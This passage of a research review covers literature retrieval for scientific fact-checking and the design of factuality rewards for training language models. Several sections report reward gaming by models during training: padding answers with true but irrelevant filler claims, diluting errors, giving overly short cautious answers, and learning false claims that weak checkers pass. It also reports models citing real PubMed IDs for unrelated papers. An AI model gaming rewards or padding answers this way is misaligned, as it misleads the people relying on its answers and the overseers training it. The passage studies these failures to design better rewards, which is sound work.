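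An agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. For the drug claim, it might try "nitrofurantoin trimethoprim prophylaxis children resistance", then replace one drug name if it found too little. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) notes that a narrow query returns too few papers and a broad one brings in noise. The clinical system in that paper starts with a keyword search limited by year, re-ranks the results by meaning, drops those below a relevance threshold, and has a language model screen the remaining abstracts. Each step removes noise but can also remove a paper that bears on the claim.

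### Small fields with their own vocabulary

More elaborate search methods don't always work better. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on research about *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba used to study how cells move and develop. Curators of a database on the organism write short statements about its genes and cite a paper for each. Wang and colleagues used 1,656 of these statements as queries and recorded where the cited paper ranked among 20,447 abstracts. A method scores 1 point for ranking the cited paper first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 for anything below tenth. The table gives the average scores.

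| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.593 |
| Keyword and embedding search, merged | 0.568 |
| Merged, then re-ranked by a small general model (MiniLM-L12) | 0.541 |
| Merged, then re-ranked by a larger general model (BGE-m3) | 0.605 |
| Merged, then re-ranked by a biomedical model (MedCPT) | 0.650 |
| Merged, then re-ranked by a model with 3 billion parameters (BGE-Gemma) | 0.707 |

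The small re-ranker gave worse results than plain keyword search. For the statement "DymA localizes to the phagosome and the cleavage furrow", keyword search ranked the cited paper second, and the re-ranker moved it down to 60th. Its new top result discussed similar parts of the cell but not the protein DymA.

In a small field, the success of a search can depend on a single name. One statement concerned the gene DetA, which appears as DET1 in the cited paper. When Wang and colleagues added the synonym from the database to the query, the paper rose from 39th to first in BGE-m3's ranking. A checker in a field without a curated list of synonyms has to guess them. The absolute scores are probably too low because other papers may support the same statement, but only the cited one counts.

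### SciFact-Open and the effect of a larger collection

The original SciFact collection has 5,183 abstracts, few enough that even a crude search does fairly well. *SCIFACT-OPEN* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) kept 279 of SciFact's claims and enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts, sampled from about 6.5 million papers in biology and medicine.

Nobody can read 500,000 abstracts for every claim, so Wadden and colleagues used pooling. Four checkers each judged the 50 best-matching abstracts per claim, and the researchers took each checker's 250 most confident support or refute verdicts. After they removed duplicates, 732 pairs of claim and abstract remained. Annotators read these and found evidence in 251. Adding the 209 pairs already known from the original dataset gave 460, and the researchers counted every other pair as NEI.

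Pooling misses some evidence. It would have found 171 of the 209 pairs already known, or 82 percent. It also favors the checkers that took part. For three of the four, F1 fell by about 15 percent when their own contributions were left out of the pool.

Even with that advantage, the four checkers scored between 16 and 32 points lower on the large collection than on the small one. MultiVerS fell from 72.5 to 52.4. Its precision held at 74 percent, but it found and correctly labeled only 41 percent of the evidence, down from 71 percent. VERT5ERINI had the opposite problem, with 67 percent recall but only 25 percent precision. MultiVerS had trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, while VERT5ERINI had trained without these extra examples. The difference hardly showed on the small collection because it contained few irrelevant abstracts to raise false alarms. These systems are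 now old, but any checker tested only on a small, tidy collection may also do worse on a large one.

The evidence was also unevenly spread, with half of the 460 pairs belonging to 34 claims, 12 percent of the total. Pooling found 19 abstracts with evidence on the claim that obesity is partly genetic, and none on whether blocking the enzyme HDAC6 shortens the lives of mice with a certain type of tumor. Much-studied claims tended to be short and to mention common subjects. A checker is therefore more likely to confirm a broad, familiar statement than a narrow one, even when both are true. A larger collection also brings more papers whose scope differs from the claim's (44 percent of a sample of 206 pairs). It brings more disagreement too, which appeared in 16 of the 81 claims with at least two evidence abstracts.

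### Checking claims with live PubMed

Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, tested how much the search matters when a current model has all of PubMed available. The test used 100 random claims from SciFact, of which 64 had an abstract that supported or refuted them and 36 had the label NEI. Two small, inexpensive Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judged every claim in four set-ups:

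- **No search:** the model answered from memory.
- **One-shot search:** a program removed common words such as "the" from the claim, sent the rest to PubMed as one query, and gave the model the top five abstracts. If PubMed found nothing that matched every word, the program accepted papers that matched any of them.
- **Agent:** the model wrote its own queries, with a limit of four searches and five results for each.
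- **Abstracts supplied:** the model received the abstracts that SciFact's annotators had used.

| Set-up | Accuracy, Gemini 3.1 | Accuracy, Gemini 3.5 | Claims with evidence for which the search found a SciFact abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55% | 59% | – |
| One-shot search | 53% | 49% | 6% for both |
| Agent | 62% | 62% | 19% and 20% |
| Abstracts supplied | 86% | 79% | – |

One-shot search found the right paper for only 4 of the 64 claims and did not improve accuracy, but it did change the errors. Working from memory, the two models labeled 4 and 9 percent of the claims NEI (not enough information). After a one-shot search, they labeled 59 and 70 percent NEI, although that was the correct label for only 36 percent. The abstracts they were given were mostly off the subject, so NEI was a reasonable answer.

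The agents wrote short queries such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure" and found the right paper about three times as often. They also stopped searching early, after an average of 1.4 and 1.7 searches per claim. With 100 claims, their lead in accuracy over the other two realistic set-ups could be due to chance. The gaps of 24 and 17 points between the agents and the same models given the abstracts are too large to be due to chance.

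Saqlain concludes that retrieval, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck. The experiment shows that these models usually judge a claim correctly once they have the right abstract. But the accuracy gap probably overstates the effect of bad searches, because SciFact's labels describe only particular abstracts. If an agent finds a different paper that settles a claim labeled NEI (not enough information), its correct answer is counted as wrong.

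The agents may have found useful papers other than the SciFact abstracts. When an agent missed the abstract for a claim that had one, it still gave the right verdict 75 percent of the time, either from other papers or from memory, so the 19 to 20 percent figure is a lower limit on how often the agents found something useful. On claims labeled NEI (not enough information), the agents agreed with the label only 33 and 42 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 86 percent when they had the abstracts. Either they were overconfident or they had found real evidence elsewhere, and someone would have to read the papers to know which. Larger models might also search better than the two small ones in this test.

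### Real identifiers for the wrong papers

Saqlain also examined the references that models without search gave from memory. These models could cite papers by their PubMed identifying numbers. They cited 335 numbers, of which 327 belonged to real papers. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from another company, judged that 3 of those 327 papers studied the subject of the claim.

One model cited an article on eyeglasses for children to support a claim about immune signaling. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so an invented number usually belongs to a real paper. Checking only that each reference exists would have passed 98 percent of these citations. The judging model was fairly reliable on a small test, accepting 21 of 25 relevant abstracts and rejecting all 25 irrelevant ones.

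The agents did much better, since they almost always cited papers that their searches had returned. The same judge rated 269 of their 399 citations as relevant. About a third were still not relevant, which matters to anyone who wants to reward citations.

### Finding the right passage

Once the checker has a paper, it may still need to find the sentences that bear on the claim. The study by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, which showed that requiring two checkers to agree can backfire, also compared ways of doing this. For 166 SciFact claims, each with one known abstract, they scored every sentence by a weighted average:

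*relevance* = α × *embedding score* + (1 − α) × *keyword score*

The best average ranking came from α = 0.9, which relies almost entirely on embeddings. With this mixture, the top-ranked sentence was correct for 56 percent of the claims, compared with 55 percent for embeddings alone and 49 percent for keywords alone. Embeddings probably do better here than in the *Dictyostelium* test because most sentences in an abstract share the same rare words, so those words don't help distinguish the correct sentences from the others. The choice made little difference to the checker because it received the top five sentences. These included a correct one for 156 claims with the mixture, 155 with embeddings and 154 with keywords.

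All the checkers then read the same five sentences for each of 2,035 other claims, so differences in their scores come from judging the evidence rather than finding it. One checker was an entailment model, which classifies a sentence as implying the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The others were small open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run.

| Checker | F1 alone | F1 when the entailment model must agree | Refuted claims it caught alone |
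|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.32 | – | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 27% |

The entailment model caught so many refuted claims only because it returned "refute" far too often; 85 percent of those verdicts were wrong. Requiring it to agree with Qwen3 corrected 11 of Qwen3's errors but overturned 133 of Qwen3's correct verdicts. The gap between Qwen3 and Mistral shows that good retrieval can't make up for a weak judge. Because all the refuted claims came from SciFact and all the "not enough information" claims came from a clinical dataset, some of the differences may reflect the style of the datasets.

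Full papers are harder to search than abstracts. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks a manuscript's citations by having GPT-5.6-terra read the cited papers. The three passages the tool picked for each claim included the annotated evidence for 98 percent of claims when the source was an abstract and 68 percent when it was a whole paper. In a separate test on 100 citations, the model's verdicts were right 73 percent of the time with the annotators' passages and 64 percent with the tool's.

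### Papers the checker can't open

Often the checker can't read the full paper. Mocan and colleagues tried to download 992 papers cited in 23 articles and succeeded with 58 percent. The rate was 86 percent in physics and in computer science, 52 percent in mathematics and 35 percent in biomedicine. Of the 421 papers they failed to get, 231 had no free copy, 113 had one that the download tool missed, and 77 lacked an identifier. Older papers were harder to get. A check of the titles confirmed only 93 percent of the downloads, so some may have been the wrong document.

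Sadeghi and colleagues obtained full text for 81 percent of their biomedical papers, compared with 35 percent here. This may be because their papers came from a dataset built around well-cited articles in prominent journals, and because a language model searching the web supplied about a quarter of the full texts. Coverage for the papers behind an ordinary medical answer is probably lower than 81 percent.

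A missing full text also makes the paper harder to find, because the search can't match words that appear only in the body. Wang and colleagues used a language model to estimate how often the cited abstract lacked the evidence for a curator's statement, and found that it did in about one case in five. For these statements, a search of abstracts alone put the cited paper among the first 1,000 results 78 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the search also covered full texts. For example, one statement was that amoebas without the gene gefE respond less to a signaling chemical called DIF. The abstract doesn't mention this result, and the paper ranked 54th when the search covered only abstracts and first when it included the full text.

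A reward that penalizes "not enough information" (NEI) verdicts would tend to score medical answers lower than equally accurate physics answers, because fewer medical papers are free to read.

### Papers that contradict a claim are harder to find

In a competition run by Gupta and colleagues, teams received 194 sentences from answers to medical questions and had to find up to three papers supporting each sentence and up to three contradicting it. A language model judged the results, and the best F1 score was 68 percent for supporting papers and 16 percent for contradicting ones. Experts graded a smaller set and found the same pattern. At most 8 percent of the papers that a system offered as contradicting a sentence actually contradicted it.

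The low scores may reflect a shortage of contradicting papers as well as bad searching, because the sentences came from answers for which experts had already confirmed supporting papers. But a checker won't know in advance whether there are contradictions to find, and this imbalance matters if its verdicts are used as a reward. If supporting papers are much easier to find than contradicting ones, a false claim will more often be labeled NEI, or even supported, than refuted.

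Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, blame embedding search, which places "the drug reduces pain" very close to "the drug does not reduce pain". In their own results on SciFact, though, filtering sentences by phrase seems to have mattered much more than the kind of search. They measured how high each system ranked a contradicting paper, using the same kind of reciprocal-rank score as the amoeba study. Plain keyword search scored 0.11. When they searched deeper and kept only sentences with a phrase such as "no evidence of", keyword search scored 0.75 and embedding search 0.77.

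Such a filter can miss a paper that reports a higher risk, which contradicts a claim of lower risk without using any negative word. The success on SciFact's small collection didn't carry over to PubMed. In the competition, the keyword system with the filter had an F1 of 9 percent for contradicting papers, which still put Sahoo and colleagues second among the teams.

### What a failed search shows

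How much an empty search tells us depends on how good the search is. Suppose there is an even chance that some abstract settles a claim. If the search would find such an abstract 95 percent of the time and finds nothing, the chance that one exists drops to about 5 percent. If the search would find it only 20 percent of the time, roughly the rate at which Saqlain's agents found the SciFact abstract, the chance drops only to

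(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

In that case the empty search has told us almost nothing.

Even a perfect search that finds nothing shows only that nobody has published on the question. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that the claim may still be true or false, so the rule in *LLMpedia* against treating silence as refutation applies here too.

As an exception, the instructions in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) let a model answer "no" because the evidence doesn't mention something, provided the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. For instance, the 2019 Cochrane review included 16 randomized trials found through a systematic search, which is good evidence against a claim that 50 such trials existed by July 2018. It can't rule out later trials or trials in adults. Five abstracts from a PubMed query are never complete enough to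 justify a "no" on these grounds.

Checkers often fail to return NEI (not enough information) when they should, on both scientific and general claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that no system in a recent general fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

The same paper separates cases where the checker received all the annotated evidence from cases where it did not, so that a bad search doesn't count as bad judgment. Outside a benchmark, nobody has marked the complete evidence in advance, but a checker can still record its queries, the databases it searched and whether it read the full text or only the abstract. This record would help distinguish a "not enough information" (NEI) verdict caused by an incomplete search from one that reflects a real gap in knowledge.

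## Rewarding answers for claims the literature supports

After the checker gives a verdict on every claim, the training program has to combine the verdicts into a single number for the whole answer. The formula matters because two reasonable ones can rank the same answers in opposite orders.

### From verdicts to one score

Suppose an answer contains *T* claims, and *S* of them receive the verdict "support". Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, use three common scores:

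- **Claim precision** is the share of claims with support: *P* = *S*/*T*.
- **Recall at K** compares the number of supported claims with a fixed target, K: *R* = min(1, *S*/K).
- **F1 at K** combines the two with the same formula as SciFact's F1.

If an answer has ten claims, eight of them supported, and K is 20, then precision is 0.80, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.53.

Precision alone favors very short answers, since an answer with only one claim scores 100 percent if that claim is supported. Recall at K corrects for this by giving credit for each supported claim, up to a target of K. But it doesn't compare the claims with a list of what the answer should contain, so an answer about preventive antibiotics could reach full recall without mentioning resistance.

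The target is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models, so it depends on which models are in the group. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could move F1 by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

All three scores treat a refuted claim and a claim labeled "not enough information" (NEI) alike, because neither counts toward *S*.

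### The FactGRPO reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) introduced a training method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. Its reward adds terms for detail and relevance to a slightly modified precision:

reward = *S*/(1 + *T*) + *a* × log(1 + *S*) + *b* × *J*

The 1 in the first denominator avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. *J* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one written by the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights *a* and *b* set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

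With 8 of 10 claims supported, the first term is 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the term rises to 18/21, or 0.86. The detail term rises too, because it also counts supported claims.

The relevance term should discourage this, but its weight is only 0.1 in the code released with the method, and the weight for detail is 0. The original answer would score at most 0.73 + 0.10 = 0.83, while the padded answer scores 0.86 even if it gets no relevance bonus.

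A supported claim that doesn't help answer the question is a filler claim. For example, Amatya and colleagues asked a model they had trained with this reward for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The first term of the reward was 0.93 for this answer. They had left the relevance term out of that training run, but a second run that included it gave similar results.

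### Testing five training methods on the same questions

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of FactGRPO and four other methods for making models more factual. Like FactGRPO, FLAME and FactAlign score the claims in long answers, while KnowRL and FAITH mainly score short answers against a known correct answer. Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five published results, although the model released with FactAlign improved on its base model.

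The researchers then used each method to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the trained models on 1,817 short questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 general requests for factual information. For the long answers, a program called VeriScore extracted the claims and checked each one against ten web search results. The table shows the results for biographies, in percent.

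| Model | Precision | Precision without credit for irrelevant claims | F1 at 20 without credit for irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

No method gave a significant overall gain over the base model on this common benchmark. FAITH had the highest precision because its answers were extremely short, averaging 0.4 supported claims per biography. FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in the last column was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. FactGRPO also lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions.

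Filler claims appeared in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies. For every method that gave long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests.

These figures don't show that the FactGRPO reward caused the filler. The base model lost about 7 points of precision on biographies when irrelevant claims stopped counting, compared with 4 for the FactGRPO model, so the model was probably already producing much of the filler before training. The study does show that the reward favors filler, since biographies with more of it received higher rewards on average. A longer training run would give the model more opportunity to learn to add filler.

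The loss of 4 to 15 points is also an upper limit. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99 percent of the automatic "relevant" labels but only 55 percent of the "irrelevant" ones. The filter therefore removed many claims that helped answer the question.

The experiment is also limited as a guide to science because it used general and biographical questions, one fairly small model, and shortened versions of some training runs. The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, 11 percent of the original, and trained only a small set of added parameters. The original paper reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9 to 47.1 percent, but we can't tell from the reproduction whether a full run would achieve that.

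Filler can raise the FactGRPO reward on any subject. For example, a model answering the parent's question could increase its reward by adding that the kidneys filter blood and that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

Results for scientific claims probably depend on the source of evidence too. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. A science checker's results could shift similarly depending on whether it uses abstracts, full papers or guidelines. The precision figures are less likely to carry over to science, because many of the biographies were of obscure people for whom a small model produces few accurate facts.

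### G-CARL: paying only for relevant claims

In *G-CARL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a medical reward that gives no credit for filler. Their model has to explain a patient's medical reports, such as blood test results, in plain language. It receives images of the reports, a question and any earlier conversation.

A program splits each answer into claims and writes a search query for each one. It then searches a collection of about 20,000 drug-label entries, 18,200 textbook passages and 16,000 passages from clinical guidelines. A language model judges whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claim is relevant to the reports or the question. Only claims that pass both tests count as valid.

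If *V* of an answer's *N* claims are valid, and K is the number of valid claims expected for this particular case, then:

*P* = *V*/*N*

*C* = min(*V*/K, 1)

factual reward = 2*PC*/(*P* + *C*)

*P* is precision and *C* is coverage. The formula is F1 at K, except that irrelevant claims don't count as valid and K varies with the case. The table compares it with the other scores, using the earlier example and K = 20.

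| Answer | FactGRPO, first term | F1 at 20 | G-CARL factual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 relevant claims, 8 supported | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus 10 true but irrelevant claims | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus 10 true and relevant claims | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only the G-CARL reward falls when the model adds filler. Under the other two rewards, the padded answer scores the same as the more informative one.

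The factual reward makes up 40 percent of the total. Another 30 percent comes from a checklist for each case, which a language model drafts and clinicians revise. The checklist gives a weight to each item a good answer should cover and subtracts points for mistakes such as ignoring the patient's main worry. The model earns the last 30 percent for presenting its reasoning in a set format, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

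Xie and colleagues trained several models on 2,200 real cases from online consultations and tested them on another 250. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5.2 scored quality on a scale from −2 to 3.

| Training | Quality | Claim precision | Checklist items covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.63 | 93.5% | 60.7% |
| Imitating reference answers | 1.72 | 94.2% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one overall score from a judge | 1.77 | 95.9% | 65.5% |
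| G-CARL | 1.83 | 96.6% | 72.2% |

G-CARL cut the share of unsupported claims by about half, from 6.5 percent in the base model to 3.4 percent, but reinforcement learning with an ordinary judge achieved most of that reduction. G-CARL's clearest advantage over that method was in coverage, and some of that advantage is expected because the checklists were part of its reward. Three clinicians who compared answers without knowing their source also tended to prefer G-CARL's, especially for medical accuracy.

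Retrieval seems to matter for the factual reward. Precision was 94.3 percent when the verifier judged claims without retrieved evidence, and 95.4 percent when the researchers dropped the factual reward and kept the other two. The difference is small, but it suggests that rewarding claims based on a model's memory may be worse than not checking them at all.

The verifier counts a claim as "supported" if the evidence states it or merely doesn't contradict it. When the search finds nothing explicit, the claim can still pass as established medical consensus. This avoids penalizing common knowledge that the collection omits, but it also means that 96.6 percent precision doesn't show that a source confirmed 96.6 percent of the claims.

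### Other ways to stop padding

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty, ε, for every claim, so a correct claim scores 1 − ε and an incorrect one scores −ε. The penalty is meant to stop the model from producing large numbers of doubtful claims, and it does, because a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being judged correct exceeds ε. It doesn't stop the model from adding claims that are true but irrelevant. With ε = 0.5, an answer with 8 correct claims out of 10 scores 8 − 5 = 3, and adding ten such claims raises the score to 18 − 10 = 8.

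Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give an answer a reward of 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer can't raise its score, because a single contradiction makes the reward 0 and an answer with none already has the maximum.

On a model with 4 billion parameters, the all-or-nothing reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 43 percent, compared with 29 percent for a reward based on the share of supported claims. In the main comparison, the claim-based reward lowered a general measure of answer quality by 22.8 percent, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by 1.4 percent. The model's answers kept nearly the same number of correct claims, so the drop in false claims didn't come simply from writing less.

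An all-or-nothing reward gives less guidance on long or difficult answers. An answer with one small error in twenty claims scores the same as one that is wrong throughout. If all the answers in a group contain an error, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Training runs on medical evidence

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the rest of a medical response is reliable. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), training this way raised accuracy by 5 points, but the share of claims with missing or unsupportive citations rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percent.

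*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a large medical model whose training included a check on individual claims. A search agent looks for evidence in authoritative medical sources, such as clinical guidelines, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The Baichuan team identifies two ways a model can exploit a reward that simply subtracts the share of claims that are not supported. It can write short, overcautious answers, or it can dilute its errors with true, low-value statements. If two of ten claims are false, adding ten true ones cuts the error rate from 20 to 10 percent without correcting either false claim.

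The team's reward is:

reward = *task score* − *g* × *weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims*

The task score measures how well the answer meets a list of criteria. The factor *g* is close to 0 when the task score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. The model therefore learns to give good answers before it faces the full penalty for errors.

To prevent dilution, the program merges claims with the same meaning and gives each remaining claim a weight. But the weight measures how closely the claim matches a sentence in the answer, not whether it helps answer the question. A new but irrelevant fact stated in its own sentence could still get a high weight and dilute the errors. Merging probably stops the model from repeating itself, but it is unclear how much it reduces filler.

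With this reward, 2.45 percent of claims were refuted and 2.07 percent were uncertain, compared with 4.68 and 3.64 percent without it. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was slightly lower, at 65.1 instead of 66.2. A plain penalty reduced errors about as much but seriously damaged the HealthBench score. The claim percentages come from a stricter version of the checking system used in training, so they may leave out errors that the system consistently misses.

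The team also had to make the check fast enough for training, where each step can produce thousands of claims. The program stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with similar meanings, which cuts outside searches by about 85 percent. The team acknowledges that the program may treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dosage, so a claim with the wrong dose could get the verdict for the right one. The small model that extracts claims during training also finds only 73 percent of the claims that GPT-5 finds, and the claims it misses can't affect the reward.

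Baichuan-M3 and G-CARL mainly check claims against guidelines, textbooks and similar sources. Some projects use research papers in training, but don't use them to reward individual claims. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), the model can search 29 million PubMed abstracts while working on a diagnosis, but the reward depends on the final outcome. *Med-R³* (2025) rewards the model for finding stronger types of evidence, ranking systematic reviews highest and expert opinion lowest.

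*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to rewarding claims that papers support. Its verifier checks clinical claims against papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and passes, flags or rejects each claim. But the reported training run seems to have left these verdicts out of the reward, because the weight labeled V was zero. So there is much more evidence about rewards based on guidelines and web pages than about rewards based on checking claims against papers.

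### How many false claims get credit

Suppose a checker passes 85 percent of true claims and 15 percent of false ones. If 80 of an answer's 100 claims are true, the checker passes on average 68 true claims and 3 false ones, so about 4 percent of the credited claims are false. If only 50 are true, it passes 42.5 true claims and 7.5 false ones, so 15 percent of the credited claims are false.

Even if the checker's accuracy stays the same, its "support" verdicts are less trustworthy when the answering model makes more mistakes. The reward is therefore least reliable on difficult questions, where the model most needs correction.

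Real checkers can be much weaker. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a claim checker as one of several rewards for a medical model at Alibaba. The checker searched for evidence and used a small language model to judge each claim. In a test, it recognized 92 percent of the correct claims but only 35 percent of the incorrect ones. The table assumes that the other 65 percent of incorrect claims all passed.

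| Share of claims that are true | False claims among those credited, 85%/15% checker | False claims among those credited, 92%/65% checker |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | 41% |

Xu and colleagues report that 88 percent of the claims their checker accepted were correct, which they consider high enough for a dependable reward. But that figure would fall on harder questions, where answers contain more errors.

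A weak checker also gives the model little reward for replacing a false claim with a true one. Each replacement raises the expected number of credited claims by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 with the 85%/15% checker, but by only 0.92 − 0.65 = 0.27 with the 92%/65% checker.

These calculations treat the checker's errors as random. In practice a checker tends to miss particular kinds of false claim, and a model in training can learn to write more of them. Suppose 80 percent of the model's claims are still true, but its false claims are now of a kind that the 85%/15% checker passes 60 percent of the time. The share of false claims among those credited then rises from 4 to 15 percent. The average reward also rises, so the model would appear to be improving.

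### The pull toward textbook claims

A true claim earns credit only if the checker finds evidence for it. This gives textbook facts a large advantage, because a few popular claims have most of the evidence.

The FactGRPO formula makes this precise. Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term only if the claim's chance of a "support" verdict is greater than the term's current value, *S*/(1 + *T*). In the earlier example, that value is 0.73. Suppose the model is considering two true additions to its answer about preventive antibiotics:

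- "Bacteria cause most urinary infections" has a 98 percent chance of a "support" verdict. Adding it raises the expected score to 8.98/12, or 0.75.
- The drug claim, which compares nitrofurantoin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, has a 40 percent chance, because the checker often fails to find the relevant trials. Adding it lowers the expected score to 8.4/12, or 0.70.

The drug claim would be far more useful to a parent choosing a treatment, but training would teach the model to leave it out. The better the rest of the answer scores, the more certain a new claim has to be before it is worth adding.

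The problem is worse for recent results. A finding from last month may be missing from the checker's collection, and an unpublished one can't have any direct support. The Baichuan reward penalizes an uncertain claim as much as a refuted one, so it discourages models from stating either kind of finding. G-CARL's verifier is more lenient when it finds no explicit evidence, but only if the claim agrees with established medical knowledge, so it would probably reject a true result that contradicts the consensus.

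The reward from Chen and colleagues avoids this penalty because a claim lowers the score only if the evidence contradicts it. But if the search finds nothing on an obscure topic, an invented claim doesn't lower the score either, so the reward provides no incentive to give the true result instead.

### Relevance filters, checklists and better checkers

A relevance filter removes filler but does not help with the drug claim, which is relevant but hard to verify. It can also remove useful claims by mistake, as the 300 hand-labeled claims showed. In training, these mistakes would push the model toward narrow answers that stay close to the wording of the question.

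A checklist can help with omissions. If the list for the parent's question includes bacterial resistance, an answer that leaves it out loses points, however many other claims it supports. The list can also include a hard-to-check claim if someone has already established it. Preparing the lists takes work, though. G-CARL's clinicians revised one for every case, which is practical for 2,200 cases but much less so for hundreds of thousands.

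Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build checklists automatically for general questions. They have the original model answer each question eight times, check the resulting claims against Wikipedia, and keep the important ones that have support. During training, one reward measures how much of the list an answer covers:

recall = *items stated correctly* / *all items on the list*

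Another reward measures how often the answer is right when it addresses an item on a list of facts, and a small model estimates the truth of every claim in the answer. Training requires no search. But the list contains only facts that the original model already produced and Wikipedia confirmed. In science, such a list would make the model favor textbook claims even more.

A stronger checker helps more directly, because better search and reading make a true but obscure claim more likely to receive credit. Combining different checkers is less certain to help. When Xu and colleagues added a judge to their claim-scoring model, accuracy on questions about drugs rose from 53.8 to 61.3 percent, but average accuracy over all the tests fell from 60.3 to 56.1 percent. They also combine the claim checker with a reward model trained on preferences about correctness and with a measure of the answering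 model's own confidence. These signals may fail in different cases, which would make it harder for an answer to exploit all of them at once.

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) weights each verdict by how much it depends on the evidence. The checker scores a claim, then scores it again after a program removes the most relevant evidence sentences. If the support score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the verdict clearly depended on those sentences, so it gets a high weight. If the score falls only to 0.85, the checker may have relied on its memory or on the wording of the claim, so the verdict gets a low weight. In a pilot test with three different checkers, the verdicts that depended most on the evidence were also the most accurate.

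The method improved factual accuracy on general questions for two models with 3 billion parameters. It might also reduce the penalty for new results. If the checker finds no evidence for a claim, there is nothing relevant to remove, so the score hardly changes and the verdict gets little weight. But verdicts on well-established findings could also lose weight. If ten abstracts report the same result, removing the best few sentences leaves plenty of support, so the verdict appears not to depend on the evidence. A version for scientific literature would probably have to remove every sentence that reports the same finding.

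## Rewarding citations and training the checker

The rewards described so far give credit for claims that a checker can confirm, wherever it finds the evidence. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward an answering model for citing sources that support its claims, and to reward a checker for correct verdicts. A citation reward is simpler to compute than a full literature check because a judge only has to read the sources cited in the answer. Training a checker does not directly change the answers, but it can make a reward based on the checker's verdicts more reliable.

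### How DR Tulu scores citations

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and research papers, then write a long answer with references. Each reference points to a snippet, a short passage from the search results, so a judge can see which text is supposed to support each claim.

The main reward in this training scores the answer against a list of criteria for the question. A separate citation reward works as follows:

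1. A program extracts the answer's claims and notes which snippets each one cites.
2. It joins all the snippets for a claim into one text.
3. A language model judges whether this text supports the claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). This number is the claim's recall, *r*. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the judge thinks it needs none, and 0 if it needs one.
4. The judge decides whether the text is relevant to the claim (1) or not (0). This is the claim's precision, *p*. A claim without a citation gets 1.
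5. The program computes *f* = 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*) for each claim (0 if both are 0) and averages the results.

The last step adds a term for format:

citation reward = 0.6 × *average f* + 0.4 × *share of cited snippet identifiers that exist*

Suppose an answer to the parent's question about preventive antibiotics makes three claims. The judgments here are invented.

| Claim | Snippets cited | *r* | *p* | *f* |
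|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claim | One, which reports the benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug claim | Two, which report fewer resistant infections with nitrofurantoin but don't name the other drug | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
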